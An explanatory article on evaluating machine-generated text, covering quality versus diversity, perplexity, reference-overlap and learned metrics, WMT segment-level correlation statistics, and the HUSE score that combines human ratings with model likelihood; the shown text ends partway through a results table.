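# Evaluating generated text when many answers are valid: scores for a population of outputs and judgements of single outputs

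## What does it mean to evaluate one text when many others would be as good?

The evaluation of generated text is the branch of natural language processing that measures how well computer programs write. Most such programs today are language models, which learn from large collections of text to predict what comes next. People use them to summarise articles, translate, tell stories and hold conversations. A headline is harder to mark than a sum, which is either right or wrong, because a news story has many good headlines and a new one isn't bad just because it differs from the one an editor printed. A less obvious difficulty is that a model may write only good headlines but produce very few different ones.

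A population-level score describes a model's outputs as a whole, while an item-level judgement is a score or verdict on a single text. The best population-level scores reflect both quality (how good the individual outputs are) and diversity (how much of the range of good answers the model can produce). Neither kind of evaluation can simply replace the other, as basic probability shows.

### Contexts, outputs and probabilities

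A context, written x, is what the model responds to, such as a prompt, an article or the dialogue so far. An output, y, is one text that the model generates for that context, and the two together make an item. A reference is a text, usually by a human writer, that serves as a known good answer. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) gives an example from newswire. The context is a report that Andre Agassi has pulled out of a tennis tournament with an ankle injury. The reference is "Agassi withdraws from Australian Open", and the model's output is "Agassi bows out of Australian Open after injury". The output is also a good answer, although its wording differs from the reference.

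Linguistics partly explains why one context has so many good answers. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) traces the variation to three points in the writing process. Writers may interpret the context differently ("I have a date" could refer to a fruit or an appointment). They may agree on its meaning but want to say different things in reply, which happens constantly in storytelling but rarely in translation. Or they may want to say the same thing but choose different words.

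The reference distribution, p_ref, gives the probability that a good writer would produce each text. If 40 of every 100 good headline writers would produce the Agassi reference, then p_ref for that headline is 0.4. Nobody can look up this probability, and a typical dataset contains only one or two draws from the distribution. Hashimoto and colleagues also allow for a p_ref defined by experts rather than average people. The model distribution, p_model, gives the probability that the model would produce each text.

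A model computes those probabilities one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. In *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns 0.44 to *all*, 0.33 to *the*, 0.15 to *your* and 0.08 to *that*. The likelihood of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. If *all* has probability 0.44 and *the* then has 0.77, the likelihood of "all the" is about 0.34. Longer texts have very small likelihoods, so researchers usually report the logarithm, which is −1.08 here.

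Sampling temperature changes these probabilities because the program divides each token's raw score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the probability of *all* rises from 0.44 to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. One network therefore has two model distributions at two temperatures, and p_model here always means the distribution the program actually samples from.

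Perplexity measures a model by the likelihood it assigns to a text. The evaluator takes a test text of N tokens that the model has not trained on, finds the probability P that the model assigns to it, and computes P^(−1/N). Lower is better. The result is roughly the number of equally likely options at each step. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a language with three words, *red*, *blue* and *green*. A model that assigns each word a probability of one third has perplexity 3 on any text. A model that assigns *red* a probability of 80% and the others 10% each has perplexity 1.89 on "red red red red blue".

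### Four headlines

Suppose a news story has exactly four good headlines, A, B, C and D, and good writers produce each of them a quarter of the time. A model has learned to produce all four, but at very uneven rates. Raters who are always right give each headline 5 out of 5.

| Headline | Good writers (p_ref) | Model (p_model) | Same model at temperature 0.5 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.862 | 5 |
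| B | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.138 | 5 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 5 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 5 |

The temperature column treats each headline as a single token to keep the arithmetic short. Every headline this model produces is good, but a hundred requests would produce about seventy copies of A, twenty-eight of B, and one each of C and D.

Current models behave much like this on simple prompts. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 96 one-line requests to 105 language models, eight times each. When asked to name a tree, the models said *oak* 95% of the time, although hundreds of answers are correct. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the replies. A marker checking whether each reply names a tree would find almost no errors.

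Such figures need a human baseline, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues in criticizing earlier work on the sameness of models. People also give the same answers when a prompt is narrow. For example, many people will complete "as busy as a" with the same word. Parikh has such a baseline, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data.

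*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compares longer texts, using stories written by people and by ten models from 44 prompts on a Reddit forum for amateur fiction. Each comparison asked which of two candidate stories had a narrative closer to a third. When the third story was human and the candidates were one human story and one by a model, an automatic method picked the human candidate only 30.8% of the time. When the third story was by a model, the method picked the candidate by the same model 80% to 90% of the time for most of the larger models. Human annotators leaned the same way on a much smaller sample. So a leading model's story can be quite close to any given human one, even though the models' stories as a group vary far less than the human ones. Changing the temperature did little to increase that variety.

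### Why an average of ratings misses the lost headlines

Write s(x, y) for the rating of output y in context x. The model's expected average rating for that context is

average = Σ p_model(y | x) · s(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. This expression is linear in p_model: blend two models half and half, and the average of the blend lies halfway between their averages. Now put in the ratings. All four headlines score 5 and the probabilities add up to 1, so the average is 5. It is 5 for the uneven model, 5 for the same model at temperature 0.5, 5 for a model that writes A and nothing else, and 5 for one that matches the good writers perfectly. More raters would not help, and neither would better ones, because the ratings contain no error to remove.

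Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove the same thing for training in which an automatic checker scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Any model that puts all its probability on correct answers gets the maximum score, whether it spreads that probability evenly or concentrates it on one answer.

Asking people to guess the author instead of rating the text does not solve the problem. Hashimoto and colleagues imagine a judge who must say whether a sentence came from the reference writers or the machine, without knowing p_model, the model's probability of producing each sentence. If the reference writers are equally likely to produce any sentence in a set of good ones, the judge can sensibly attribute every sentence in the set to them. The judge is then wrong half the time, whether the model is perfect or only ever produces one sentence from the set.

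Matters get worse when the ratings differ slightly. Let A score 5.0 and the other three 4.9. Perfect agreement with good writers now earns 4.925, the uneven model earns 4.97, and a model that only ever writes A earns 5. (*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) has a similar example with three answers, and the effect matters a great deal once developers train on such scores.)

Giving rare answers higher scores can separate the uneven model from the good writers, but it also rewards a model that repeats one rare answer. If C and D get ten points each, the uneven model averages 5.1 and the good writers 7.5, but a model that writes only C averages 10. Under any fixed scoring, some model with a single answer does at least as well as a varied one, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. To avoid this, the score has to depend on how often the model produces an answer, or on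 what else it produces.

### Perplexity fails in the other direction

Perplexity does depend on how often a model produces each output, because it is calculated from the probabilities the model gives the references. If the four headlines are the test set, and each is again treated as one token, a model that matches the good writers has perplexity 4. The uneven model has perplexity 15, because two of the four probabilities multiplied together are 0.01.

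That product causes the problem. Suppose a model agrees with good writers on every sentence in a test set of a thousand, except for one that it can never generate. Its probability for that sentence is zero, so the product over the whole set is zero and the perplexity is infinite, even though raters reading the model's outputs would notice nothing wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues use such a case to show how badly perplexity can misjudge a nearly perfect model.

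A modern network rarely gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because its last step assigns every token some probability. Zeros appear when developers sample more cautiously, for instance by always taking the most likely token or by excluding unlikely ones. Researchers are therefore tempted to compute perplexity on the full distribution but show raters text that was sampled cautiously. Hashimoto and colleagues found that papers reporting both perplexity and human ratings almost always did this. Readers then believe that one model is both varied and good, when the variety and the quality belong to two different models. To address this, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a combined score, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation).

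Perplexity can also make a very poor model look good. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a mixture that uses an excellent model 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. It gives any good sample at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most the logarithm of 100, about 4.61. Their samples were images, but the same arithmetic applies to text. For an article of 500 tokens, that difference raises perplexity by less than 1%, though 99 articles in 100 would be gibberish. For a ten-token headline it could raise perplexity by nearly 60%, so the problem mainly affects long texts. They also describe the reverse case, a lookup table of stored training examples, which produces convincing samples but has poor likelihood on anything new.

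*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that choosing the model with the lower perplexity does not always pick the more accurate one. If a model becomes more confident, it must also become correspondingly more accurate, or the other model will have the lower perplexity.

### Who needs an average, and who needs a verdict

Someone choosing between two models needs a score for each model as a whole, and one output is a poor guide to that. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models, and one complained that a single output from model A could have come from model B. The same paper shows a batch of biographies of invented historical figures, most of them named Elara. Someone who read only one biography would find the name reasonable and wouldn't know that it was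 repeated.

The interviewees often drew five to ten outputs to get a sense of what a prompt produces. Ten draws from the four-headline model contain neither C nor D about 82% of the time. Even a perfect model leaves out at least one of the four headlines in about 22% of such batches, so a sample this small may make a model look better or worse than it is.

Other people need to judge a single output. A developer chasing a bug wants to know which output went wrong, a filter has to pass or block each headline before anyone reads it, and many training methods need a number for each output. A population score offers them little, and *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) also criticizes scores that compare whole distributions for folding different kinds of failure into one number. But judging outputs one at a time can't reveal the uneven model's fault, because every headline it wrote deserves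 to pass and the fault lies in the ones it didn't write.

### When the missing answers matter

Whether a model should cover all the good answers depends on the task. Hashimoto and colleagues require this coverage and say it matters for open-ended work such as dialogue and stories, but they grant that for some tasks any good answer will do. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, distinguish eight types of task. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so variety would be an error, whereas "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. A question about the number of divisors of 196 can be solved by different methods but has only one correct result. Responses to a request for a riddle or for gift ideas can differ in almost every way.

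The use matters as much as the prompt. An editor who wants one headline for tonight's page loses nothing by using the uneven model, but an editor who is brainstorming will keep seeing A and B. Several of Reif and colleagues' interviewees were generating artificial datasets by sending the same request many times, such as a request for a movie review, and uniform output was a serious problem for them. A lack of variety can also be a problem in mathematics. Lochab and colleagues report that training on correctness often raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds but lowers the chance that at least one of many does, because the model tries a narrower set of solutions.

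All of this assumes that someone can tell when two answers differ. The four headlines are distinct by assumption, but real ones might be paraphrases of each other. Jain and colleagues had people label 105 pairs of responses as the same or different. The labels matched 90% of the time overall and 74% for creative writing, the lowest of any task type tested.

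## What does comparison with a reference answer miss?

The oldest automatic metrics for generated text also depend on similarity between texts, because they score an output by how closely it resembles a reference. A program can score a million outputs this way without anyone reading them. But these metrics can give low scores to good outputs that don't resemble the reference, which matters far more when judging a single output than when ranking whole systems.

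Overlap metrics score an output by the words or characters it shares with a reference. BLEU, for many years the usual metric in machine translation, measures the share of one- to four-word runs in the output that also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. chrF compares runs of characters instead, so *withdrawn* partly matches *withdraws*. ROUGE-L, common in summarisation and question answering, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Dividing the sequence's length by the output's length gives precision, and dividing it by the reference's length gives recall. The score combines the two, here as a harmonic mean.

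In the Agassi example, the output "Agassi bows out of Australian Open after injury" shares three words in order with the reference, "Agassi withdraws from Australian Open", so precision is 3/8, recall is 3/5, and ROUGE-L is 0.46. The false headline "Agassi withdraws from French Open" shares four of the reference's five words and scores 0.80. Plain BLEU gives both headlines zero because neither shares a four-word run with the reference. BLEU was designed for whole test sets, where such runs are easier to find.

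Newer metrics are meant to compare meanings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes several. BERTScore uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent each word in its context. It matches words whose embeddings are similar, so "bows out" can get credit for matching "withdraws". COMET-22 is a neural network trained on people's past ratings of translations. It predicts a rating from the source text, the translation and the reference. A related metric, COMETKiwi, doesn't use the reference.

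Comparing embeddings helps when good writers would express the same message in different words, but much less when they would say different things, as in storytelling, because a good story with another plot differs from the reference in meaning as well as wording.

### A case from question answering

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, measured the problem on MS MARCO, a collection of questions with reference answers. Each system received a question and up to ten paragraphs of source text, and generated a free-form answer. Crowdworkers judged whether the answers were correct, and the researchers compared those judgements with ROUGE-L scores on 1,455 different answers.

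| | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | ROUGE-L below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 285 (19.6%) | 815 (56.0%) |
| Incorrect | 19 (1.3%) | 336 (23.1%) |

A high score was good evidence that an answer was correct, since 94% of the high-scoring answers were. But 71% of the low-scoring answers were correct too, so a low score was almost no evidence of an error. A developer who used 0.5 as a pass mark would have rejected about three quarters of the correct answers, including a definition of onomatopoeia that scored 0.23 because its wording differed from the reference. In one of the rare cases where wrong answers scored high, the reference itself was wrong. It gave 37 to 41 weeks as the age at which a mother can feel a fetus move, and two systems that gave the same answer got a perfect score.

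Correlation measures this agreement. It is 1 when two measures rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they have no linear relation. Item-level correlation compares the scores of single outputs, and system-level correlation compares the average scores of whole systems. ROUGE-L agreed well with the crowdworkers on the systems' average scores, but for one system, FastQA, its item-level correlation with human judgement was only 0.31.

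Not all of the shortfall is the metric's. Chaganty and colleagues estimated that disagreement between annotators contributed a variance of 0.14, almost as much as the real differences in correctness between answers (0.15). Even a perfect metric would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.72 with a single annotator's verdicts. (The same paper uses these quantities to build an estimator that combines a few human ratings with many metric scores.)

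These systems are long obsolete, but today's models tend to write longer and freer answers, which would probably overlap even less with a short reference. Comparing embeddings instead of words doesn't necessarily help. On 2,000 news summaries, Chaganty and colleagues compared a similarity score based on sentence embeddings with the amount of editing each summary needed. About 18% of the summaries scored well but needed heavy editing, and 14.5% scored badly but needed little. This mismatch arose partly because the editors were fixing the language, whereas the metric mostly compared content.

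### How a metric can rank systems well and items badly

A metric with an item-level correlation of only 0.31 can still be useful for ranking. Suppose the true quality of a system's outputs has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the metric adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3. Variances add, so the metric's scores have a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, and the item-level correlation is 1/√10, or about 0.32. If one output is truly a point better than another, this metric scores it higher only 59% of the time.

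If we average the scores of 1,000 outputs from each of two systems, each average has a standard error of √10/√1000 = 0.1, because averaging n independent scores divides their standard deviation by √n. The standard error of the difference between the averages is about 0.14. If one system is truly half a point better, that gap is 3.5 standard errors, and the metric would rank the two systems in the wrong order about once in 5,000 tries. Across many systems whose true averages vary with a standard deviation of half a point, the system-level correlation would be about 0.98, even though averaging doesn't make the metric's score for any single output more accurate.

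This works only because the errors are random and cancel out. If the metric also takes a point off every paraphrase, and the better system paraphrases everything, that system's half-point lead becomes a half-point deficit. Scoring more outputs then only makes the evaluator more certain of the wrong ranking.

Real metrics have biases of this kind. Chaganty and colleagues describe a series of summarisation contests in which developers tuned their systems to ROUGE until the scores matched those of human summaries, although human judges saw hardly any improvement. In translation, some systems generate many candidates and keep the one that a metric scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) carries a warning that its automatic ranking may favour such systems and will be replaced by a human one. To study the effect of this tuning, Lavie and colleagues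 used a selected set of systems to recalculate how well each metric's ranking agreed with people's. COMET-22's agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, where 1 is perfect, while chrF's stayed at about 0.79. This suggests that the tuning had distorted COMET-22, a trained metric, more than chrF, which simply counts matching character sequences.

A bias can also concern style. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) separate adequacy (how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source) from fluency (how natural it reads). In five sets of expert annotations, adequacy and fluency favoured different systems in 26% to 33% of system pairs. Current metrics generally favour adequacy, so a system that writes more natural prose can score lower, and averaging over more segments doesn't correct this. The usual tests of metrics don't expose this bias well because,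 as Shayegh and colleagues found, the systems in those tests differ more in adequacy than in fluency, which gives an advantage to metrics that favour adequacy.

### Testing a metric on single outputs

Machine translation researchers have studied item-level scoring in unusual detail, because the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares metrics with human scores on thousands of segments. A segment is one stretch of source text, which was a single sentence until 2024 and has been a longer passage since. If N systems each translate M segments, there are N × M human scores and as many metric scores. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, set out the ways to compare them:

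- No-grouping calculates one correlation over all N × M translations.
- Group-by-item calculates a correlation among the N translations of each segment, then averages over segments.
- Group-by-system calculates a correlation among the M translations by each system, then averages over systems.

Someone choosing among several translations of one sentence should look at group-by-item results, while someone deciding which of a single system's translations to send to a human reviser should look at group-by-system results. The MS MARCO figure of 0.31 is a group-by-system result.

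No-grouping correlation has a serious flaw, because a metric can score well just by recognising source texts that are hard for every system. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports results for a control metric that uses only the source text and ignores the translation. On English-to-German data from 2024, its no-grouping correlation with human scores was 0.262, higher than BERTScore (0.201) and chrF (0.142). Yet it can't rank translations of the same segment, because it gives them all the same score.

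Good translations cause a different difficulty because many of them are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues used human scores in which experts mark each error and subtract points for it. For English to German in 2022, the two translations had the same score in 53% of pairs, and neither had any errors in 40% of pairs. The traditional statistic, Kendall's τ, compares the number of pairs that the metric and the humans rank in the same order with the number they rank in opposite orders. No version that WMT had used gave a metric credit for recognising a tie.

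Metrics differ greatly in how often they produce ties. COMET-22, whose scores are long decimals, gave both translations the same score in 1.3% of the English-to-German pairs, while a metric that prompts GPT-4 for a score did so in 69.6%. Ties could also inflate a metric's measured correlation. If every translation of a segment gets the same score, the correlation for that segment is undefined, and evaluators left such segments out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one metric's scores into a few coarse steps. This created ties on the hard segments, which removed them from the average, and the metric's measured correlation rose sharply.

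Their alternative is pairwise accuracy with ties:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied in both) / all pairs.

A metric that reports scores to many decimal places will almost never give two outputs the same score. Tie calibration addresses this by treating two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a set threshold. The evaluator chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy over the test set.

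Suppose four systems translate one segment. A minor error costs 1 point and a major error 5, and two metrics score the results.

| Translation | Errors | Human score | Fine-grained metric | Coarse metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| B | none | 0 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| C | one minor | −1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| D | one major | −5 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The fine-grained metric gets four of the six pairs right, an accuracy of 0.67. It correctly puts A and B above C and D, but it wrongly puts D above C and separates A from B, which should tie. With a threshold of 0.03, A and B count as tied and accuracy rises to 0.83. A threshold of 0.04 would also tie B with D, and accuracy would fall back to 0.67. The coarse metric correctly ties A with B and puts D last, but it doesn't separate C from the error-free translations. Its accuracy is also 0.67, and no threshold improves it.

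So the fine-grained metric has the higher accuracy, even though it scored a translation with a major error above one with a minor error. Dilanni and Deutsch object that accuracy ignores how large the differences are. They propose Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which takes the difference in score between every two translations of the same segment, in both directions, and pools these differences across all segments. PDP is the Pearson correlation between the human differences and the metric's. If the four translations were the whole test set, the fine-grained metric would have a PDP of 0.42 and the coarse one 0.98.

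PDP also did better than calibrated accuracy on two checks with real data. A control metric that scores translations without using the source should rank low, because it can't check whether the meaning is right. On the 2024 English-to-German data, it ranked 6th of 26 by calibrated accuracy and 16th by PDP. Repeat rounds of human annotation of the same translations should rank high. On data from 2023, two such rounds ranked first and second by PDP, but fifth and eighth by calibrated accuracy. However, Dilanni and Deutsch found that a single extreme score can distort PDP badly. A proofreader, whose job is to correct minor errors, might also reasonably prefer calibrated accuracy.

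### The 2025 and 2026 results

WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well metrics agree with humans on whole systems. For each pair of systems, it compares how strongly the human scores and the metric scores support the conclusion that one is better. For segments, WMT used calibrated accuracy in 2025 and PDP in 2026. The 2025 figures below come from Lavie and colleagues and are averages over 14 language pairs. The 2026 figures come from *Hy-MT3* (2026), a Tencent Hunyuan Team report that reproduces the official results, and are averages over eight translation directions.

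| Metric | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2025 (accuracy) | Systems, 2026 | Segments, 2026 (PDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |

In 2025, GPT-4.1 was the best metric for ranking systems, but on single segments it did much worse than chrF, a character-matching metric from 2015. Lavie and colleagues call the old metrics' strength surprising and explain it only partly, pointing to harder source texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages. Ties may also have contributed, because calibration can add ties to a metric's scores but can't break existing ones. References still helped that year. The trained metric MetricX-25 scored 0.539 on segments with a reference and 0.524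 on those without.

In 2026 the order on segments reversed. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which used no references, was far ahead of chrF on segments (0.736 against 0.601) but only slightly ahead on systems (0.924 against 0.890). Judged only by the system-level results, the two would seem nearly interchangeable. The Tencent team's own metric, which prompts the same Gemini model with a detailed marking scheme, did slightly better still on segments, at 0.744.

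The change since 2025 doesn't measure progress in the metrics alone, because the test changed too. It used a new statistic, and annotators now saw three translations side by side. According to the task description (WMT, 2026), the references would also be machine translations, either corrected by people or selected by people or programs. In 2025, professional translators wrote the references from scratch. The change in references may have affected chrF and BERTScore most, since they depend entirely on the reference.

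Ordering several translations of a segment is also easier than deciding whether one of them is good enough. In 2026, WMT added a task in which a metric must label each segment as error-free or not, which requires a cut-off as well as a score. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, compare two systems that separate good translations from bad about equally well. One performs better at its best cut-off, but its performance drops quickly if the cut-off is slightly off. For their own entry, they looked for a system that would tolerate a misplaced cut-off, because the annotation method was new and they couldn't know what human annotators would count as error-free.

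### More references

When a good answer scores low because it doesn't resemble the reference, the obvious remedy is to collect more references. The program compares the output with each one and keeps the highest score. Adding "Agassi pulls out of Australian Open with ankle injury" as a second reference raises the ROUGE-L of the headline in which Agassi "bows out" from 0.46 to 0.71.

But under this rule, another reference can raise a score and never lower it. "Agassi withdraws from French Open" keeps its 0.80, and the equally false "Agassi bows out of French Open after injury" also scores higher with the new reference. More references therefore help when good answers score low, which was by far the more common error on MS MARCO, but not when bad answers score high. They can even cause more errors of the second kind, because a wrong answer gets full marks if it matches a single mistaken reference.

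An evaluator needs more references when there are more good answers. In the four-headline example, a good writer's new headline has a 25% chance of exactly matching a single reference. With four references from independent writers the chance is 68%, and with ten it is 94%. If there are 1,000 equally likely good headlines, the chance with ten references is 1%, and an evaluator would need about 3,000 references to reach 95%.

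Those numbers are too pessimistic for translation, because metrics such as BLEU and chrF give partial credit for text that partly matches a reference. The source text determines most of the content, so a few references may contain much of the wording that good translators would use. Even so, WMT ran both metrics with one reference per segment in 2025, since each extra reference means paying another translator.

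No number of references is enough for an open-ended task. If each sentence of a ten-sentence story can be written in five ways, the story has almost ten million versions with the same plot. Baan and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the valid sentences of English or give a finite set of properties that defines them. Even with a complete set of references, the scores wouldn't reveal the lost headlines, because everything the uneven model writes would still get full marks.

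## How can human ratings and model likelihood be combined into one score?

HUSE is based on how well a classifier can tell a model's texts from those of good writers. A program picks a context and shows the classifier a text, such as a headline, that is equally likely to come from a writer or the model. The classifier can safely attribute any gibberish to the model, and can attribute headlines that the model almost never produces to the writers. It can do no better than chance only if the model produces the same texts as the writers at the same rates.

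Hashimoto and colleagues wanted a single score because researchers had no agreed way to weigh quality against diversity. Of 26 papers on text generation at the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 14 reported human ratings and a separate measure of diversity, six reported only human ratings, and six used no human ratings. One common measure of diversity counts the different word sequences a model produces across all contexts. A model with one memorised answer per context scores well on this measure, as long as the answers differ.

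### The best possible classifier

L* is twice the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach in this game. Guessing is wrong half the time, so L* ranges from 0, where the best classifier is always right, to 1, where it does no better than guessing.

Take one context and one possible text y. The game shows y from a good writer with probability ½ p_ref(y) and from the model with probability ½ p_model(y). A classifier that answers "writer" whenever y appears is wrong with probability ½ p_model(y), and one that answers "model" is wrong with probability ½ p_ref(y). The best classifier accepts the smaller error for every text, so

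L* = 2 · Σ ½ min(p_ref(y), p_model(y)) = Σ min(p_ref(y), p_model(y)).

L* is therefore the amount of probability that the two distributions have in common. (With many contexts, it is the average over them.) Statisticians more often report the opposite quantity, the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |p_ref(y) − p_model(y)|.

This is the share of probability that would have to move from some texts to others to turn one distribution into the other. The smaller of two numbers equals half their sum minus half the gap between them, and each distribution sums to 1. Adding up over all texts gives L* = 1 − TV. (A footnote in the paper drops the factor of one half, but the appendix includes it, and the equation fails without it.)

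For the uneven model with four headlines, the overlap is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. The distance is 0.48, because 45 percentage points of probability would have to move from A and 3 from B to bring C and D up to 0.25 each.

L* also gives sensible values in the two cases where perplexity is misleading. The nearly perfect model that can never generate one particular sentence has an L* of 0.999 if good writers produce that sentence one time in a thousand. The mixture that produces noise 99% of the time has an L* of at most about 0.01.

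### Why two numbers are enough

An evaluator can estimate the distance by counting how often each text occurs in samples from both sources, but only when there are few possible texts, such as four headlines. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely good headlines and the model matches the writers perfectly. Samples of forty headlines from each source would have only one or two in common, so the measured distance would be about 0.96 although the true distance is 0. An evaluator could instead train a neural network to play the game, but Hashimoto and colleagues considered such classifiers too unreliable in 2019.

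Their solution rests on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a good writer produced the text. The coin makes both sources equally likely beforehand, so the halves cancel:

P(writer | x, y) = p_ref(y | x) / (p_ref(y | x) + p_model(y | x)).

The best classifier labels a text "writer" when this probability is above one half, which happens exactly when p_ref is larger than p_model. The probability is 26% (0.25/0.95) for headline A, 47% for B, and 96% for C and D. A text's wording, length and subject may help the classifier, but only by helping to estimate p_ref and p_model. Once both are known, nothing else about the text can lower the classifier's error.

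The evaluator therefore only has to classify points in a plane, rather than texts that can differ in countless ways. A classifier with less information can't beat the best one, so twice its lowest error is always at least L*. An evaluator can therefore replace the two probabilities with imperfect substitutes and still get an upper bound on L*.

### Substitutes for the two probabilities

The probability comes directly from the model. Hashimoto and colleagues divide the log-likelihood of a sentence by its length so that long and short sentences are comparable. They found that this gave lower scores than the raw probability, which is better here because the score is an upper bound and a lower value makes it tighter.

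The estimate of p_ref came from workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, who saw a news story and a headline and rated how typical the headline was. The six options ran from "Very Typical", for something the worker would expect to see all the time, through "Average" and "Specific" to "Rare" and "Invalid". "Invalid" covered headlines with clear factual or grammatical errors. Twenty workers rated each text, and their average rating became its score. The workers needed a good approval record on the site but didn't have to pass any other test. Up to 20% of the answers looked careless, though the carelessness didn't seem to depend on the sentence.

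To check that people can estimate frequency, the researchers compared such ratings with how often sentences occur on the discussion site Reddit. The correlation between the average rating and the logarithm of the frequency was 0.92. This is strong evidence for short, common sentences, which each occurred from roughly ten to a hundred thousand times. Headlines are a harder case because a particular headline for a particular story may occur only once, so nobody can check its rating against a frequency.

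The appendix bounds the error caused by using substitutes for the true probabilities. Let I be the information, in bits, that the true probabilities would add about the best classifier's answer once the substitutes are known. The upper bound then exceeds L* by at most 2(1 − 2^(−I)), which is 0.014 when I is 0.01 bits and 0.13 when I is 0.1 bits. The formula shows that the error is small when the substitutes lose little information, but it can't provide an error bar in practice because measuring I would require p_ref.

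### From ratings to a score

The full procedure has five steps.

1. Take 100 contexts, with one reference and one fresh model output for each, which makes 200 texts.
2. Find the length-normalised log-likelihood and the average rating of every text. Each text is now a point in a plane.
3. Rescale both numbers to have a variance of 1, so that neither dominates the distances between points.
4. Hide the label of one point, find the 16 points nearest to it, and predict the label that most of them have. Do this for each of the 200 points in turn.
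5. Double the share of wrong predictions. The result is HUSE.

With 200 texts, a HUSE of 0.53 means 53 predictions were wrong. The nearest-neighbour method needs no training and, with enough data, can follow a boundary of any shape. Leave-one-out testing predicts each label from the other points only, so no text counts as evidence about itself. The rescaling also means that renumbering the rating options would not change the score, so the paper's inconsistency about the rating scale is harmless. The text gives the scale as 1 to 5, the appendix gives 0 to 5, and one headline has an average of 5.3.

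Running the same procedure on the ratings alone gives HUSE-Q, the quality score. People can notice bad texts but not missing ones, so Hashimoto and colleagues attribute any further drop, once the likelihoods come in, to a lack of diversity. They define

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

The shortfalls then add up: (1 − HUSE-Q) + (1 − HUSE-D) = 1 − HUSE.

All four headlines have the same rating, so a classifier that uses only ratings can do no better than chance, and HUSE-Q is 1. The likelihoods separate A and B, which the model overproduces, from C and D, so HUSE falls to 0.52. HUSE-D is 1 + 0.52 − 1 = 0.52. The table gives the values a perfect classifier would reach for this model and some variants.

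| Model | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the good writers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uneven model | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Uneven model at temperature 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Writes only A | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Matches the good writers, but 10% gibberish | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Uneven model, but 10% gibberish | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The last row shows a weakness in the split. Adding gibberish raised HUSE-D from 0.52 to 0.62, even though the model's good headlines are exactly as lopsided as before. This happens because HUSE-D measures only the part of the difference that the ratings don't already capture. HUSE can't be negative, so HUSE-D can't fall below 1 − HUSE-Q, and a model with terrible ratings always gets a high diversity score. HUSE-D is informative only when HUSE-Q is also fairly high.

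### Four tasks and two temperatures

Hashimoto and colleagues tested neural networks on four single-sentence writing tasks: headlines for news stories, last sentences for short stories, replies to Reddit comments, and free-standing sentences in the style of newswire. For the story endings, they also tested a retrieval system, which copies the ending of the most similar story in its training data.

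| Task and method | HUSE-Q | HUSE-D | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, temperature 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Story endings, temperature 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Story endings, retrieval | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Reddit replies, temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
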